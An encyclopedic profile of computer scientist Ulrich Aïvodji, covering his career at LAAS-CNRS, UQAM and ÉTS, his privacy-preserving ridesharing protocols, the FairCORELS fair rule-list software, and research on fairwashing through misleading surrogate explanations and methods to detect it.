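# Ulrich Aïvodji: career and research in privacy and trustworthy machine learning

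## Career, collaborators and current role

Ulrich Matchi Aïvodji is a computer scientist at École de technologie supérieure (ÉTS), an engineering school in Montréal, where he leads the Trustworthy Information Systems Lab. He first worked on protecting personal data. Since 2018 he has also studied machine-learning models, which are programs that learn from past cases how to decide new ones. He looks in particular at whether these models treat groups of people fairly and whether anyone can explain their decisions. In *Fairwashing* (2019), he and five co-authors introduced the notion of fairwashing, in which a company makes an unfair model look fair by giving a misleading explanation of it.

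Aïvodji trained as an engineer before he took up research. He holds a state diploma in computer engineering from Morocco's École Nationale des Sciences Appliquées, according to *For a Responsible and Ethical Use of Data*, an undated ÉTS profile.

### From Toulouse to Montréal

Aïvodji did his doctorate at LAAS-CNRS, a Toulouse laboratory of the French national research centre, and defended it at Université Toulouse III – Paul Sabatier on 24 January 2018. His thesis, *Technologies respectueuses de la vie privée pour le covoiturage* (2018), asked whether a ridesharing service could match drivers and riders without exposing where their trips start and end. Because the work involved both route planning and cryptography, he had a supervisor for each side and belonged to two of the laboratory's research groups. Marie-José Huguet works on optimization, the mathematics of finding the best route or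 pairing, and Marc-Olivier Killijian works on dependable computing and privacy. The university funded the work through a grant programme for priority themes.

Aïvodji's link with Montréal began a year and a half before the defence. In the acknowledgements, he thanks Professors Sébastien Gambs and Jean-Marc Robert for welcoming him into their labs there in the summer of 2016. Gambs, of Université du Québec à Montréal (UQAM), also co-wrote Aïvodji's first journal article that year, on choosing meeting points for shared rides, and became his closest collaborator. Robert later co-supervised one of Aïvodji's master's students at ÉTS, Meghana Bhange, on a privacy-preserving system for resolving complaints.

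Aïvodji's postdoctoral position with Gambs began in 2018, according to *Ulrich Aïvodji*, a page from the UQAM laboratory LATECE. His research broadened during this period. He described his research there as privacy, interpretability and fairness in machine learning, and the four papers that LATECE lists from 2019 cover most of these topics. One is the fairwashing paper. Another describes a way to remove bias from data before training a model on it, and a third describes an attack that uses a model's answers to infer the kind of data behind them. The fourth proposes a smart home that uses federated learning, in which devices train a shared model without sending their raw data to a central server. Aïvodji wrote it with Gambs and Alexandre Martin, whom Gambs lists in *Team* as a former master's student who worked on the security of connected devices.

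He moved from UQAM to ÉTS between September 2020 and November 2021. *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (2020), which he wrote with Gambs and Alexandre Bolot, lists his affiliation as UQAM. The 3 November 2021 version of *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* lists it as ÉTS, with a footnote explaining that he did the work at UQAM. He was supervising students at ÉTS by the summer of 2022, the date of the earliest student project on his ÉTS staff profile, *Ulrich Aïvodji*.

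Aïvodji was most likely promoted from assistant to associate professor around the middle of 2026. He still described himself as an assistant professor on his own site in June, but signed a recruitment notice, *Trustworthy AI Assistants for Scientific Research* (2026), as "Associate Professor" on 17 August. Mila, the Québec artificial intelligence institute to which he also belongs, still listed the old title in English on 17 November, in *Ulrich Aivodji*. Mila was already using "professeur associé" in French in 2024, but this looks more like a loose translation than an early promotion, because he used the lower title himself for another year and a half.

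### Who he works with

Aïvodji has continued to publish with his collaborators from Toulouse and UQAM. ÉTS's *Liste des publications de "Aïvodji, Ulrich"* had 29 items as of 24 September 2026, or 27 after removing the duplicate entries for a conference paper listed twice and an article listed in both English and French. Gambs co-authored 13 of them, from the 2016 article to a conference paper of June 2026. Huguet, the thesis supervisor, co-authored eight. Six of those eight have the same five authors: Aïvodji, Gambs, Huguet, Mohamed Siala and Julien Ferry, a doctoral student at LAAS-CNRS whom Gambs counts as part of his own team. That group mostly applies optimization to fairness and privacy, so Aïvodji's Toulouse training carried over into his later subject. Françoise Fessant, an engineer at Orange Labs who sat on his thesis jury, co-authored a 2020 survey with him on privacy in published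 movement data.

Satoshi Hara of Osaka University and Hiromi Arai of RIKEN, a Japanese research institute, wrote the 2019 and 2021 fairwashing papers with him and Gambs. A smaller part of his work, unrelated to fairness, covers the performance of data-centre networks and the use of blockchains (shared, tamper-resistant ledgers) to coordinate federated learning.

ÉTS also gives citation counts from Scopus, a commercial index of academic literature. The smart-home paper has the most, with 101, followed by the ridesharing article on meeting points with 94 and the first fairwashing paper with 76. Scopus covers preprints and workshop papers unevenly, so counts in other indexes will differ. The first two papers fall outside the work on fairness and explanation that has occupied most of his time since. Older papers also tend to have more citations, and no paper on the list from 2023 or later has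 more than 21.

### The lab and its students

The Trustworthy Information Systems Lab says it designs and deploys trustworthy information and communication systems, which in practice means work on security, privacy, optimization and machine learning. In October 2025 it had two doctoral and two master's students. A year later, Mila listed six doctoral students, three master's students and a postdoctoral researcher under Aïvodji, as well as two visiting researchers. The two institutions may count members differently, but the group has clearly grown.

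Most of the research theses have a second supervisor, and several of these supervisors are people from earlier in his career. The details below come from his ÉTS staff profile as of October 2026.

| Student | Co-supervisor | Topic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maryam Babaei | Sébastien Gambs | Security and privacy risks of explanations of models |
| Eliott Baltz | Satoshi Hara | Explanations that protect privacy and resist manipulation |
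| Louis Tremblay Thibault | Marc-Olivier Killijian | Security of verifiable homomorphic encryption |
| Patrik Kenfack | Samira Ebrahimi Kahou | Reducing bias with limited information on who belongs to which group |
| Meghana Bhange | Elliot Creager | Protective optimization technologies |

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with data that stay encrypted, and the verifiable kind adds a proof that it did so correctly. Protective optimization technologies let people counter an algorithmic system that harms them, without waiting for its owner to fix it. Babaei and Baltz are in effect working on two parts of the same problem, since an explanation can reveal too much about the data behind a model and can also mislead its reader.

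Kenfack's topic arose because most methods for making a model fair require the gender or ethnicity of the people in the data, which organisations often don't have or may not collect. ÉTS describes the aim as systems that correct imbalances themselves, such as a medical model working better for men than for women, even when the groups that need protection haven't been identified in advance. It also mentions a plan to adapt a system's recommendations to subgroups, for instance by age, without making the results worse for anyone else.

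The Trustworthy Information Systems Lab lists five supporters: two research councils (the federal Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council and the natural sciences and technology branch of the Fonds de recherche du Québec), the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), ÉTS, and Compute Canada for computing.

### Advisory roles and the 2026 project

Outside ÉTS, Aïvodji is an associate academic member of Mila and a regular member of Obvia, an observatory based in Québec that studies the effects of AI and digital technology on society. ÉTS also lists his affiliations with the International Laboratory on Learning Systems and two research clusters of IVADO, a Montréal AI research consortium. One cluster deals with AI governance and the other with ethics, inclusion and Indigenous engagement.

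He has sat on the expert group of a programme that CIFAR runs with Mila since at least May 2025, when CIFAR listed him as a member. According to CIFAR's *AI Insights for Policymakers*, officials from any level of government can book free office hours with the group's researchers or ask them to review the technical side of a draft policy. He returned to the subject of his thesis when Québec's commission on ethics in science and technology consulted him, Gambs and four other academics for *Les risques et enjeux éthiques des véhicules connectés* (2026), a report on cars that collect and transmit data. In it, the commission counts location data among the most worrying kinds for privacy, because a commute between home and work can be enough to identify a driver.

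The Commission de l'éthique en science et en technologie states that its positions do not necessarily reflect those of the people it consulted, so that report can't be taken as Aïvodji's opinion. He has taken part in public events, including one on data anonymization that Obvia's page *Ulrich Aïvodji* links to Québec's new privacy law. His papers are the main source for his own views, though nearly all of them have co-authors.

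Aïvodji's newest project differs somewhat from his earlier work. In the notice of August 2026, he advertised a postdoctoral position on trustworthy AI assistants for scientific research, with applications due by 15 September. He and Hugo Larochelle, the scientific director of Mila, are to supervise it jointly. The two probably already knew each other's work. CIFAR lists both in its expert group, and Larochelle, according to Mila's *AI Insights for Policymakers*, co-founded *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, where Aïvodji has published five papers since 2024.

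The notice lists four themes: AI-assisted peer review, verifiable mathematical reasoning, the evaluation of language models (including their fairness), and the division of work between scientists and AI systems. Aïvodji has worked on evaluation and fairness before. Peer review and mathematics are new to him, but they raise a similar concern, because a reviewer's report or a proof, like an explanation of a credit decision, can look convincing and be wrong. His recent papers had already been moving towards language models, with tests of how well they avoid revealing personal information. At the time of the notice, the project was still a plan with an open position and had no results.

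### The vocabulary of the fairness papers

Aïvodji's work since 2018 depends on a few terms with fairly exact meanings.

A *black-box model* is a model whose internal workings the person examining it cannot see, either because the owner keeps them secret or because the model is too complicated for anyone to follow. The usual example is a bank's credit-scoring system, where an applicant or auditor can observe only the inputs and outputs.

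A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of such a model's decisions produced after training. Often this means fitting a second, much simpler model, called a surrogate, to the first one's outputs. The surrogate might be a short decision tree that a person can read. *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* distinguishes a global explanation, where the surrogate imitates the black-box model everywhere, from a local one, where it only has to match it near a single case. Other techniques, which don't use a surrogate, may rank the inputs by influence, highlight the parts of an image that mattered, or give the applicant a counterfactual explanation, which is an example showing what would have to differ in their data for the decision to change.

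The alternative is to build a readable model from the start. Aïvodji and colleagues point out in the 2019 paper that this requires the cooperation of whoever trains the model. An outsider can construct a post-hoc explanation without that cooperation, but it describes a surrogate that imitates the black-box model. Many different surrogates can match the black-box model's predictions about equally well, and somebody has to choose which one to show.

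A *sensitive attribute* is a personal characteristic, such as gender or race, by which one compares groups for fairness. *Demographic parity* is the requirement that favourable decisions be equally frequent in each group. The fairwashing papers mainly measure how far a model falls short of it:

unfairness = |P(favourable | group 1) − P(favourable | group 0)|

P(favourable | group 1) is the probability that a member of group 1 gets the favourable answer, and the vertical bars around the whole expression mean that only the size of the gap counts, not which group is ahead. Suppose a bank approves 120 of 200 men who apply for a loan and 45 of 100 women. The rates are 0.60 and 0.45, so the unfairness is 0.15, or 15 percentage points. Zero would mean equal approval rates, and 1 would mean that everyone in one group gets a loan and nobody in the other does.

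The measure doesn't account for whether the decisions were right. A bank could reduce it to zero by refusing everybody. It also doesn't distinguish a model that treats equally qualified people differently from one that reproduces a difference already present in the data. The same model can therefore look a good deal better or worse depending on whom one compares. Aïvodji and colleagues report figures for a standard test, predicting from 1994 US census records who earns more than $50,000 a year. One of their models, a random forest (which combines the votes of many decision trees), has an unfairness of 0.16 between men and women. The gap is 0.09 among people who did earn more than $50,000 and 0.06 among those who didn't.

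Aïvodji and colleagues chose demographic parity for the 2019 paper because, in their view, it reflects bias in the training data as well as bias from the learning process. They saw equalized odds, a common alternative that compares the two groups' error rates, as focusing on bias from the learning process.

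## Doctoral research on private ridesharing

Aïvodji's thesis concerns ridesharing in which drivers fill empty seats on trips they are already making, as on BlaBlaCar. The service must match drivers with riders and choose their pick-up and drop-off points. Existing services do both by collecting everyone's locations, and he asked whether a service could do the same without collecting them.

A record of someone's trips can reveal where they live and work, their habits and whom they know. Removing names doesn't help much. Aïvodji cites Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues, who found that four known locations were enough to pick out 95% of the roughly 1.5 million people in a set of phone records without names. He also treats departure times and means of transport as private, since both can help an observer narrow down an address. Someone who takes the subway, for instance, probably lives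 near a line.

A common way to protect personal data is to add random noise to the results. Yuca, Matyunin and colleagues explain in *A Survey on Privacy-Preserving Computing in the Automotive Domain* (2025) that this works poorly for ridesharing because the match has to be exact. Aïvodji instead used homomorphic encryption and other cryptographic methods.

### The first protocol: Priv-2SP-SP

Aïvodji started from 2SP-SP ("two synchronization points shortest path"), a method that both his supervisors had helped devise in 2013. For one driver and one rider, it finds the pick-up and drop-off points that minimize the sum of their arrival times. The rider may walk or use public transport before and after the shared ride. The solution is optimal, but both users must give a central computer their origins, destinations and departure times.

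Priv-2SP-SP, which Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2016) published in *Meeting points in ridesharing*, does without the central computer. The two users' devices talk to each other directly:

1. Each device works out which stations (possible meeting points) its owner can reach from the origin, and from which ones the owner can get to the destination. These lists and the travel times stay on the device.
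2. The devices compare their lists by private set intersection, a cryptographic protocol by which two parties learn which items they share and nothing about the rest.
3. The driver's device computes the driving time of every route from a shared pick-up to a shared drop-off and sends the results to the rider's device. The driver gets this job because she may have constraints of her own, such as a preferred highway.
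4. Each device adds its owner's private travel time before and after the shared ride, ranks the routes from fastest to slowest, and gives them points by rank.
5. The devices exchange their points, and the route with the highest combined score wins.

The version of private set intersection that Aïvodji describes uses simple algebra on encrypted numbers to find the stations that a driver and a rider have in common. Suppose the driver can reach stations 3 and 7. Her device builds the polynomial (x − 3)(x − 7), which equals zero only at those two values, and sends its coefficients to the rider in encrypted form. The rider's device can calculate with them but not read them. For each station on the rider's list, it calculates the polynomial's value, multiplies it by a random number, adds the station's own number and sends back the encrypted result. For station 7 the polynomial is zero, so the driver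 decrypts the result to 7. For station 5 it is −4, so she gets −4 times an unknown random number, plus 5, which looks like any other random number. Only the driver learns the shared stations, so the rider has to trust her to pass them on correctly.

### What the ranking costs

The devices exchange points rather than travel times because travel times would reveal too much about a rider's location. If a driver knew how many minutes a rider needed to reach each of several stations, she could draw the matching area around each station on a map and narrow down the rider's location to where the areas overlap. Aïvodji calls this a triangulation attack. A ranking reveals only an order of preference, though this still leaks a little information. He suggests adding randomness to the scores to make the ranks harder to recover.

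The drawback is that a ranking ignores how much better one route is than another. Take three routes, with no waiting time at the pick-up, and give 3, 2 and 1 points by rank:

| Route | Driver's time | Rider's time | Total time | Driver's points | Rider's points | Total points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 30 min | 40 min | 70 min | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Q | 31 min | 45 min | 76 min | 2 | 1 | 3 |
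| R | 32 min | 20 min | 52 min | 1 | 3 | 4 |

P wins with 5 points, although R would save 18 minutes in total. R is two minutes worse than P for the driver, who ranks it two places lower, and twenty minutes better for the rider, who ranks it only one place higher.

The loss was much smaller in Aïvodji's tests. He generated 200 random pairs of trips in Toulouse and compared the private protocol's results with those of 2SP-SP. When the two users' origins were about 2 km apart, and their destinations were too, the private protocol's solutions took 4.4% more travel time on average (54 minutes against 52). When the distances were 800 m, the difference was 2.45% (49 minutes against 47).

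Priv-2SP-SP was also faster than 2SP-SP, taking 0.67 seconds against 1.09 in the first group and 0.49 against 0.68 in the second. In the first group, private set intersection alone took up 45% of the driver's computing time and 56% of the rider's, but the protocol saved time by searching less. The devices widened their search by one minute of travel at a time and stopped once they had a meeting point in common, whereas 2SP-SP searched the whole network for the best answer. A central service that accepted slightly worse answers could presumably take a similar shortcut, so the faster times don't show that protecting privacy requires no extra computation.

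### The second protocol: PPLD4R

Priv-2SP-SP had three flaws that Aïvodji wanted to remove. It treated every point in the transport network as a possible station (75,837 of them in Toulouse), which made the cryptography slow. Its ranking left out waiting time and could also miss the best route, as in the example.

His second protocol, PPLD4R, uses a short public list of stations, such as transit stops and shopping-centre car parks. Since both users know the list, they no longer need private set intersection, and the driving times between all the stations can be computed in advance.

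To include the wait, the devices only have to determine which user reaches each pick-up later. For example, if both users leave at the same time and the driver needs 10 minutes to get there and the rider 15, the two journeys plus the five-minute wait come to 30 minutes, which is twice the longer journey. So whoever arrives later counts their own journey to the pick-up twice, and the other user leaves theirs out. The devices use a secure comparison protocol to determine the order of arrival without revealing the times.

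PPLD4R also replaces the ranks with actual travel times, which it disguises. The driver sends her times encrypted. The rider's device adds his corresponding time and the same secret random number to each, then returns the encrypted totals. If that number were 1,000, the driver in the example would decrypt 1,070, 1,076 and 1,052, and would correctly choose R.

The driver seems able to learn something about the rider's data, although Aïvodji argues that she sees only random-looking numbers and so learns nothing. The rider has to use the same secret number for every route, or the totals would no longer be in the right order. But the driver knows her own times, and subtracting them from the totals leaves 1,040, 1,045 and 1,020. This tells her that Q takes the rider five minutes longer than P, and that R takes him twenty minutes less than P. With dozens of stations she would have thousands of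 such figures, and differences in travel time to known places can help to locate someone. On this point PPLD4R appears to protect the rider less well than the ranks did.

The private ridesharing system finds better routes. Aïvodji tested it on 1,000 simulated trips within Toulouse and 1,000 from Nantes to Rennes, with 64 stations in each case. It chose the same meeting points as a version of 2SP-SP restricted to those stations. Each pair of users exchanged about 249 KB of data.

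PPLD4R's computation took 0.18 seconds, while the central method took 1.3 seconds in Toulouse and 6.1 between Nantes and Rennes. The 0.18 seconds exclude the time each device needs to compute its owner's travel times, which it can do beforehand. Including this step adds about 0.3 seconds in Toulouse and 1.4 between Nantes and Rennes, so PPLD4R is still faster. However, Aïvodji attributes its speed mainly to the driving times computed in advance, which a service without privacy protection could also use.

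### Matching many drivers and riders: SRide

Both protocols assume that a driver and a rider have already found each other. *SRide* (Aïvodji, Huguenin and colleagues, 2018) also covers the matching, and a chapter of the thesis describes the same system. A rider could run PPLD4R with every available driver, but with 1,000 drivers this would take about three minutes and 244 MB of data. SRide therefore rules out most drivers first.

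For this filtering step, each user replaces the exact origin and destination with districts, and the departure time with a slot of 15 or 30 minutes. The user's device packs all three into a single number. In the thesis's example, a trip from district 6 to district 12 in slot 18 is encoded as 6,732 for both riders and drivers, while a trip from district 6 to district 4 in slot 17 is encoded as 6,692. The service's computer subtracts each driver's encrypted number from the rider's and adds a secret random number to the result. The rider and the service then run an equality test, from which the rider learns only whether the rider's and driver's numbers match.

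The rider runs PPLD4R with each driver who passes the filter, to find the meeting points and the cost of the shared trip. The service then collects these costs and assigns drivers to riders to minimize the total cost. It never receives a location in readable form.

To test SRide, Aïvodji and his co-authors simulated 1,000 drivers and 1,000 riders travelling from Nantes to Rennes, about 110 km, all leaving between 5 and 6 p.m. They chose these cities because the trip was common in 19 months of listings that Aïvodji had collected from Covoiturage-libre.fr, a French ridesharing site. The thesis gives these averages for one rider:

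| | 15-minute slots | 30-minute slots | No filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Candidate drivers | 22 | 43 | 1,000 |
| Time | 5 s | 9 s | 3 min |
| Data | 5 MB | 11 MB | 244 MB |

The conference paper has the same times but only a little over half as much data. Short slots use fewer resources but give riders less privacy, because the service sees the cost of each candidate match and can narrow down the possibilities more easily when there are few candidates. With 30-minute slots, 75% of riders had more than 20 candidates, compared with 55% with 15-minute slots.

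The filter must also miss some good matches. It won't match two people who live on opposite sides of a district boundary, or a driver leaving at 5:29 with a rider leaving at 5:31. The tests compare SRide's time and data use with those of the unfiltered approach but not the quality of the final matches, so it's unclear how many good matches the filter misses.

The filtering could also become too slow as a service grows. When Aïvodji and colleagues increased the number of drivers from 1,000 to 10,000, the time for its main part rose from about half a second to 79 seconds. That may not matter for a small service like Covoiturage-libre.fr, which had only 1,309 rides in all of France on its busiest day, but BlaBlaCar already had 35 million members.

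### Users who break the rules

Aïvodji concludes that a ridesharing service can protect location data without degrading its performance. His results mostly support this for users who cooperate, apart from the small loss in Priv-2SP-SP and the matches that SRide's filter may miss. But the security analysis and the running times depend on users being "honest but curious", meaning that they follow the protocol and never lie about their own data, but try to learn what they can from the messages they receive.

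A dishonest user could do much more. In Priv-2SP-SP, a driver could claim that she can reach every station in the city, and private set intersection would then give her the rider's complete list. In the thesis, Aïvodji acknowledges that malicious users might invent reachable areas, either to extract information or to move the meeting point in their favour. He suggests a system that certifies users' locations and versions of the cryptography that can withstand cheating. He notes that the stronger cryptography would need more computation and data, but he didn't build or time it, so his claim about performance is untested against dishonest users.

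He considers similar cases for SRide. A malicious driver could tamper with other drivers' entries, but the service can prevent this by discarding everything outside that driver's own position in the list. Protecting against a rider who cheats in the equality test would again require stronger cryptography. Aïvodji considers it reasonable to trust the service to follow the protocol, because getting caught breaking it would damage its reputation. This seems slightly at odds with his introduction, where he lists Uber's privacy scandals of 2014 and 2015, including the real-time tracking of riders for entertainment. As a fallback, he proposes handing the service's tasks to a few randomly chosen drivers.

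In *TOPPool*, Pagnin, Gunnarsson and colleagues (2019) describe SRide's reliance on a central party as a shortcoming and propose a system without one. However, their system has to compare users pair by pair, and they call finding an equally private but faster method a major open problem.

Aïvodji assumes that the service doesn't collude with drivers or riders, but he doesn't analyse what several users could learn by pooling their information. Collusion between users has been a weakness in protocols for ride-hailing, where professional drivers pick up passengers on demand. One of these protocols is ORide, which Kévin Huguenin, a co-author of SRide, helped to design. According to *Driver Locations Harvesting Attack on pRide* (2022), four colluding users could locate every driver taking part in ORide by triangulation. *Cryptanalysis of a Privacy-Preserving Ride-Hailing Service from NSS 2022*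 (2025) describes an attack on another protocol. The attack combines data from several drivers answering the same request, and it works despite features that the designers had added to prevent such attacks. Neither attack targets SRide.

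## Fair models and misleading explanations

At UQAM, Aïvodji worked with Gambs and the Toulouse researchers Ferry, Huguet and Siala to develop software for building models that are both fair and simple enough to read. While there, he also worked with Gambs, Hara, Arai and others on how a company could use a simple model to hide the unfairness of a complicated one.

### Rule lists and FairCORELS

The software, FairCORELS, produces rule lists. A rule list is a model made of if-then rules, which the user tries in order, with a default answer if none applies. Aïvodji, Ferry and colleagues (2021), in *FairCORELS, an Open-Source Library for Learning Fair Rule Lists*, give an example with three rules. It is for the census test, where a high income means more than $50,000 a year:

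1. If the person is a high-school graduate without further education and works more than 40 hours a week, predict a low income.
2. Otherwise, if the person is between 36 and 61 and has a professional occupation, predict a high income.
3. Otherwise, if the person had a capital gain of about $7,074 or more, predict a high income.

If none of the rules applies, the prediction is a low income. A 45-year-old professional who stopped at high school and works 50 hours a week fits the first two rules. The prediction follows the first, so it is a low income. If the same person worked 40 hours, the prediction would be a high income. This difference is odd, but anyone who reads the list can see it and object.

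FairCORELS extends CORELS, an earlier program by Elaine Angelino and colleagues that looks for the rule list with the lowest score on this measure:

score = share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

λ (lambda) is a small penalty that keeps the list short. At 0.001, the value used in the 2021 tests, an extra rule is worth adding only if it corrects more than one prediction in a thousand. FairCORELS also requires the list's unfairness on the training data to stay below a limit the user chooses. It offers six measures of unfairness, including demographic parity.

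The program arranges the possible lists as a tree, in which each branch starts with one rule and divides wherever another could follow. There are far too many branches to try them all, so the program calculates the best score that any list with a given opening could reach. It can do this because later rules can't correct the opening rules' mistakes, and every further rule adds to the penalty. If the program has already found a fair list with a better score, it drops the whole branch. It also uses the fairness limit to rule out branches.

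If the search finishes, it proves that no other list made from the same candidate rules scores better on the training data within the limit. Users usually have to stop it earlier (after 2.5 million nodes in the tree, in the 2021 tests) and get the best list found so far, without that proof.

Aïvodji and colleagues report these averages for the census data, over five ways of dividing the records into training and test sets:

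| Rule list | Accuracy | Unfairness between men and women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No fairness limit | 81.7% | 0.066 |
| Limit of 0.016, as in the example | 79.3% | 0.014 |
| "Low income" for everyone | 75.2% | 0 |

The limit removes about four fifths of the unfairness and lowers accuracy by 2.4 percentage points. Three quarters of the people in the data have a low income, so a model that predicts a low income for everyone is already right 75.2% of the time. The fair list loses more than a third of the improvement over that baseline.

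None of these lists includes gender. TISL Lab's *Learning fair rule lists with FairCORELS* (2021) explains that the program uses gender during training to measure unfairness but leaves it out of the rules. The first list in the table is still unfair because it relies on attributes such as occupation and working hours, which can differ between men and women.

*Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019), an earlier version of this work by Aïvodji, Ferry and colleagues, found that FairCORELS outperformed other fair models that people can read and was competitive with fair models that they can't. In *Leveraging integer linear programming to learn optimal fair rule lists* (2022), the same five authors applied integer linear programming, a standard optimization technique, to the search for rule lists.

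### The 2019 fairwashing paper

A fair rule list accurately describes a bank's decisions if the bank uses it to make them, but it may be misleading if the bank decides with a black-box model and presents the list as an explanation. Aïvodji and colleagues examined the second case in 2019. They define fairwashing as promoting the false perception that a model respects ethical values. In this case, it means showing people a surrogate that is fairer than the black-box model it is supposed to describe.

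The usual check on a surrogate is its fidelity, the share of cases in which it gives the same answer as the black-box model:

fidelity = number of people for whom the two models agree ÷ number of people

Aïvodji and colleagues imagined a group of people who complain about a model's decisions and ask for one explanation that covers them all. They tested two random forests, one for the Adult Income census dataset and one for ProPublica Recidivism, which is used to predict which offenders in Florida will reoffend within two years. The sensitive attributes were gender and race.

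On Adult Income, Aïvodji and his coauthors found a surrogate that agreed with the black-box model in 90.8% of cases and had an unfairness of 0.058, compared with the model's 0.13. On ProPublica Recidivism, the surrogate agreed in 74.8% of cases and had an unfairness of 0.080, compared with the model's 0.17. The second result is less worrying, because a surrogate that disagrees with the model in a quarter of cases shouldn't convince a careful auditor.

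They also ran FairML, a tool that ranks how strongly each input affects a model. On Adult Income, gender came second for the black-box model and last for the surrogate. On ProPublica Recidivism, race fell from fifth place to thirteenth. Someone who examined only the surrogates would have concluded that gender and race hardly mattered.

Misleading explanations were even easier to produce for one person at a time, because the surrogate then had to match the model's decision only for that person. The researchers tested this on 2,634 women in the census data who had received an unfavourable answer from the model. For each woman, they found a rule list that gave the same answer and had zero unfairness among people with similar records.

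### Why high fidelity doesn't establish fairness

Fidelity counts how often two models disagree but not who is affected. Suppose a bank decides on loans for 100 men and 100 women, and its surrogate gives these answers:

| | Both approve | Only the bank approves | Only the surrogate approves | Both refuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 55 | 5 | 0 | 40 |
| Women | 45 | 0 | 5 | 50 |

The surrogate agrees with the bank on 190 of 200 people, so its fidelity is 95%. The bank approves 60 men and 45 women, an unfairness of 0.15. The surrogate approves 55 men and 50 women, which lowers the unfairness to 0.05, because all ten decisions that differ narrow the gap. With two groups of equal size, each percentage point of disagreement can change the unfairness by up to two percentage points.

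Aïvodji and his co-authors argue that the law leaves room for this. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires explanations of automated decisions that significantly affect people, but in their view it doesn't specify what makes an explanation valid. They call this a legal loophole that a dishonest company could use. The paper is a proof of concept on public datasets, meant to raise awareness, and gives no example of a company that has done it.

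### New people and new models

In 2019, Aïvodji and his co-authors noticed that their surrogates were slightly less faithful for people outside the group that had complained. This suggested that a misleading explanation could be caught by testing it on people the company hadn't prepared for. An old explanation might also no longer fit after a company updated its model.

Aïvodji and colleagues tested both ideas in the 2021 paper, and neither worked well. They used four datasets, four kinds of black-box model and four measures of unfairness. Their surrogates included logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted inputs to estimate a probability. These surrogates were less than half as unfair as the black-box model, but their fidelity was still above 92% on the census data and above 81% on the recidivism data. The results were similar on new people. Some surrogates showed a clear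 drop in fidelity, but an auditor who looked for one would miss most of the misleading explanations.

The surrogates also fitted models they were not made for. One made for a neural network agreed with it in 95% of cases, and with three other kinds of model in 93% to 95%. All four models had learned the same task from the same data, so they presumably agreed with one another about most people, which makes this result less surprising. An update to the model that changed many decisions would be a harder test.

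Fidelity alone is a poor indicator of fairwashing risk, so the 2021 paper proposes measuring the risk with a method from Amanda Coston and colleagues. The auditor sets a minimum fidelity, say 95%, and calculates the range of unfairness among surrogates of a given type that reach it. If even the fairest surrogate is about as unfair as the black-box model, the company can't choose an explanation that makes the model look much fairer. If the range extends far below the black-box model's unfairness, the risk is high. For logistic regression, the range was wider on the census data than on the recidivism data, which fits the finding that fairwashing was easier on the census data.

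This range measures the opportunity for fairwashing, but a wide range doesn't show that a company took advantage of it. The authors suggested judging a particular explanation by looking for patterns that its overall fidelity hides, such as low fidelity for some subgroups.

### Detecting a misleading explanation

Aïvodji and Gambs pursued that suggestion with Nicolas Papernot's group at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute. *Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini et al., 2022) presents FRAUD-Detect, a test it describes as the first method for detecting fairwashing.

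The auditor compares the surrogate's approval rates for each group, separately for people the black-box model approved and people it refused. In the loan example, the surrogate approves 55 of the 60 men the bank approved (92%) and all 45 of the women. Among applicants the bank refused, the surrogate approves none of the 40 men and 5 of the 55 women (9%). A surrogate that isn't designed to mislead also makes mistakes, but they should be about equally common in both groups. Overall fidelity would not show this difference, because it is 95% for both men and women.

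FRAUD-Detect combines the differences into a single number, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the divergence exceeds a threshold, the test flags the surrogate. In the experiments, the divergence rose as the surrogates became more misleading. For one pair of models on the recidivism data, halving the surrogate's unfairness quadrupled the divergence.

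The auditor doesn't need access to the black-box model. The people who complained can supply their data and the decisions they received, and the auditor can run their cases through the surrogate. The auditor also needs to know which group each person belongs to. With this information, an auditor could calculate the black-box model's unfairness for these people directly by counting the approvals. So a misleading explanation is probably most dangerous for individual applicants, who can't see anyone else's decision. The test adds evidence about whether the company's explanation is honest.

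Even a surrogate built in good faith usually makes an unfair model look slightly fairer. Suppose a surrogate approves 95% of the people whom the bank approves and 5% of those whom it refuses, among men and women alike. It approves 59% of the men (0.95 × 60% + 0.05 × 40%) and 45.5% of the women, so the unfairness falls from 0.15 to 0.135. Shamsabadi and colleagues prove that whenever the black-box model is unfair, some difference remains between its unfairness and the surrogate's. Their result sets aside surrogates that look less fair than the original, which a company would have no reason to show. An auditor therefore can't treat every difference as a sign of dishonesty.

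The result also depends heavily on the threshold. Shamsabadi and colleagues tested the method against a company that knows about it, using a recidivism model with an unfairness of 0.214. With a threshold of 0.2, a surrogate with zero unfairness could still pass. With a threshold of 0.1, the fairest surrogate that passed had an unfairness of 0.107, so the company could hide only half of the model's unfairness. The divergence varies with the data and the models, so no single threshold suits every audit, and a very strict one would presumably flag some honest companies. The method covers only demographic parity and yes-or-no decisions. Shamsabadi and colleagues say they would need further assumptions about the data to extend it to fairness measures that use the correct answers, or to decisions with more than two outcomes.

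### Explanations that work better for some groups

Explanations can also be worse for one group when nobody is trying to mislead. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022), which Aïvodji co-wrote, examines differences in explanation quality between groups, such as lower accuracy for women than for men. It reports that these differences were more likely with complex, non-linear models and with certain explanation methods. In a hospital, a doctor who relies on such explanations could catch a model's mistakes about men more often than its mistakes about women.

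Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied the same kind of gap and treated an explanation as fair if its fidelity is equally high for every protected group. That is a sensible standard for the quality of an explanation, but it can't rule out fairwashing, because the misleading surrogate in the loan example would meet it.

### Work by other researchers since then

More recent papers mostly extend Aïvodji's findings to other kinds of explanation and audit. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) give the example of a bank that tells a rejected applicant she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. It doesn't tell her that she would also have got it as a man. Both explanations are true, but the bank had said it preferred explanations with the fewest changes, so by its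 own standard it should have given her the second.

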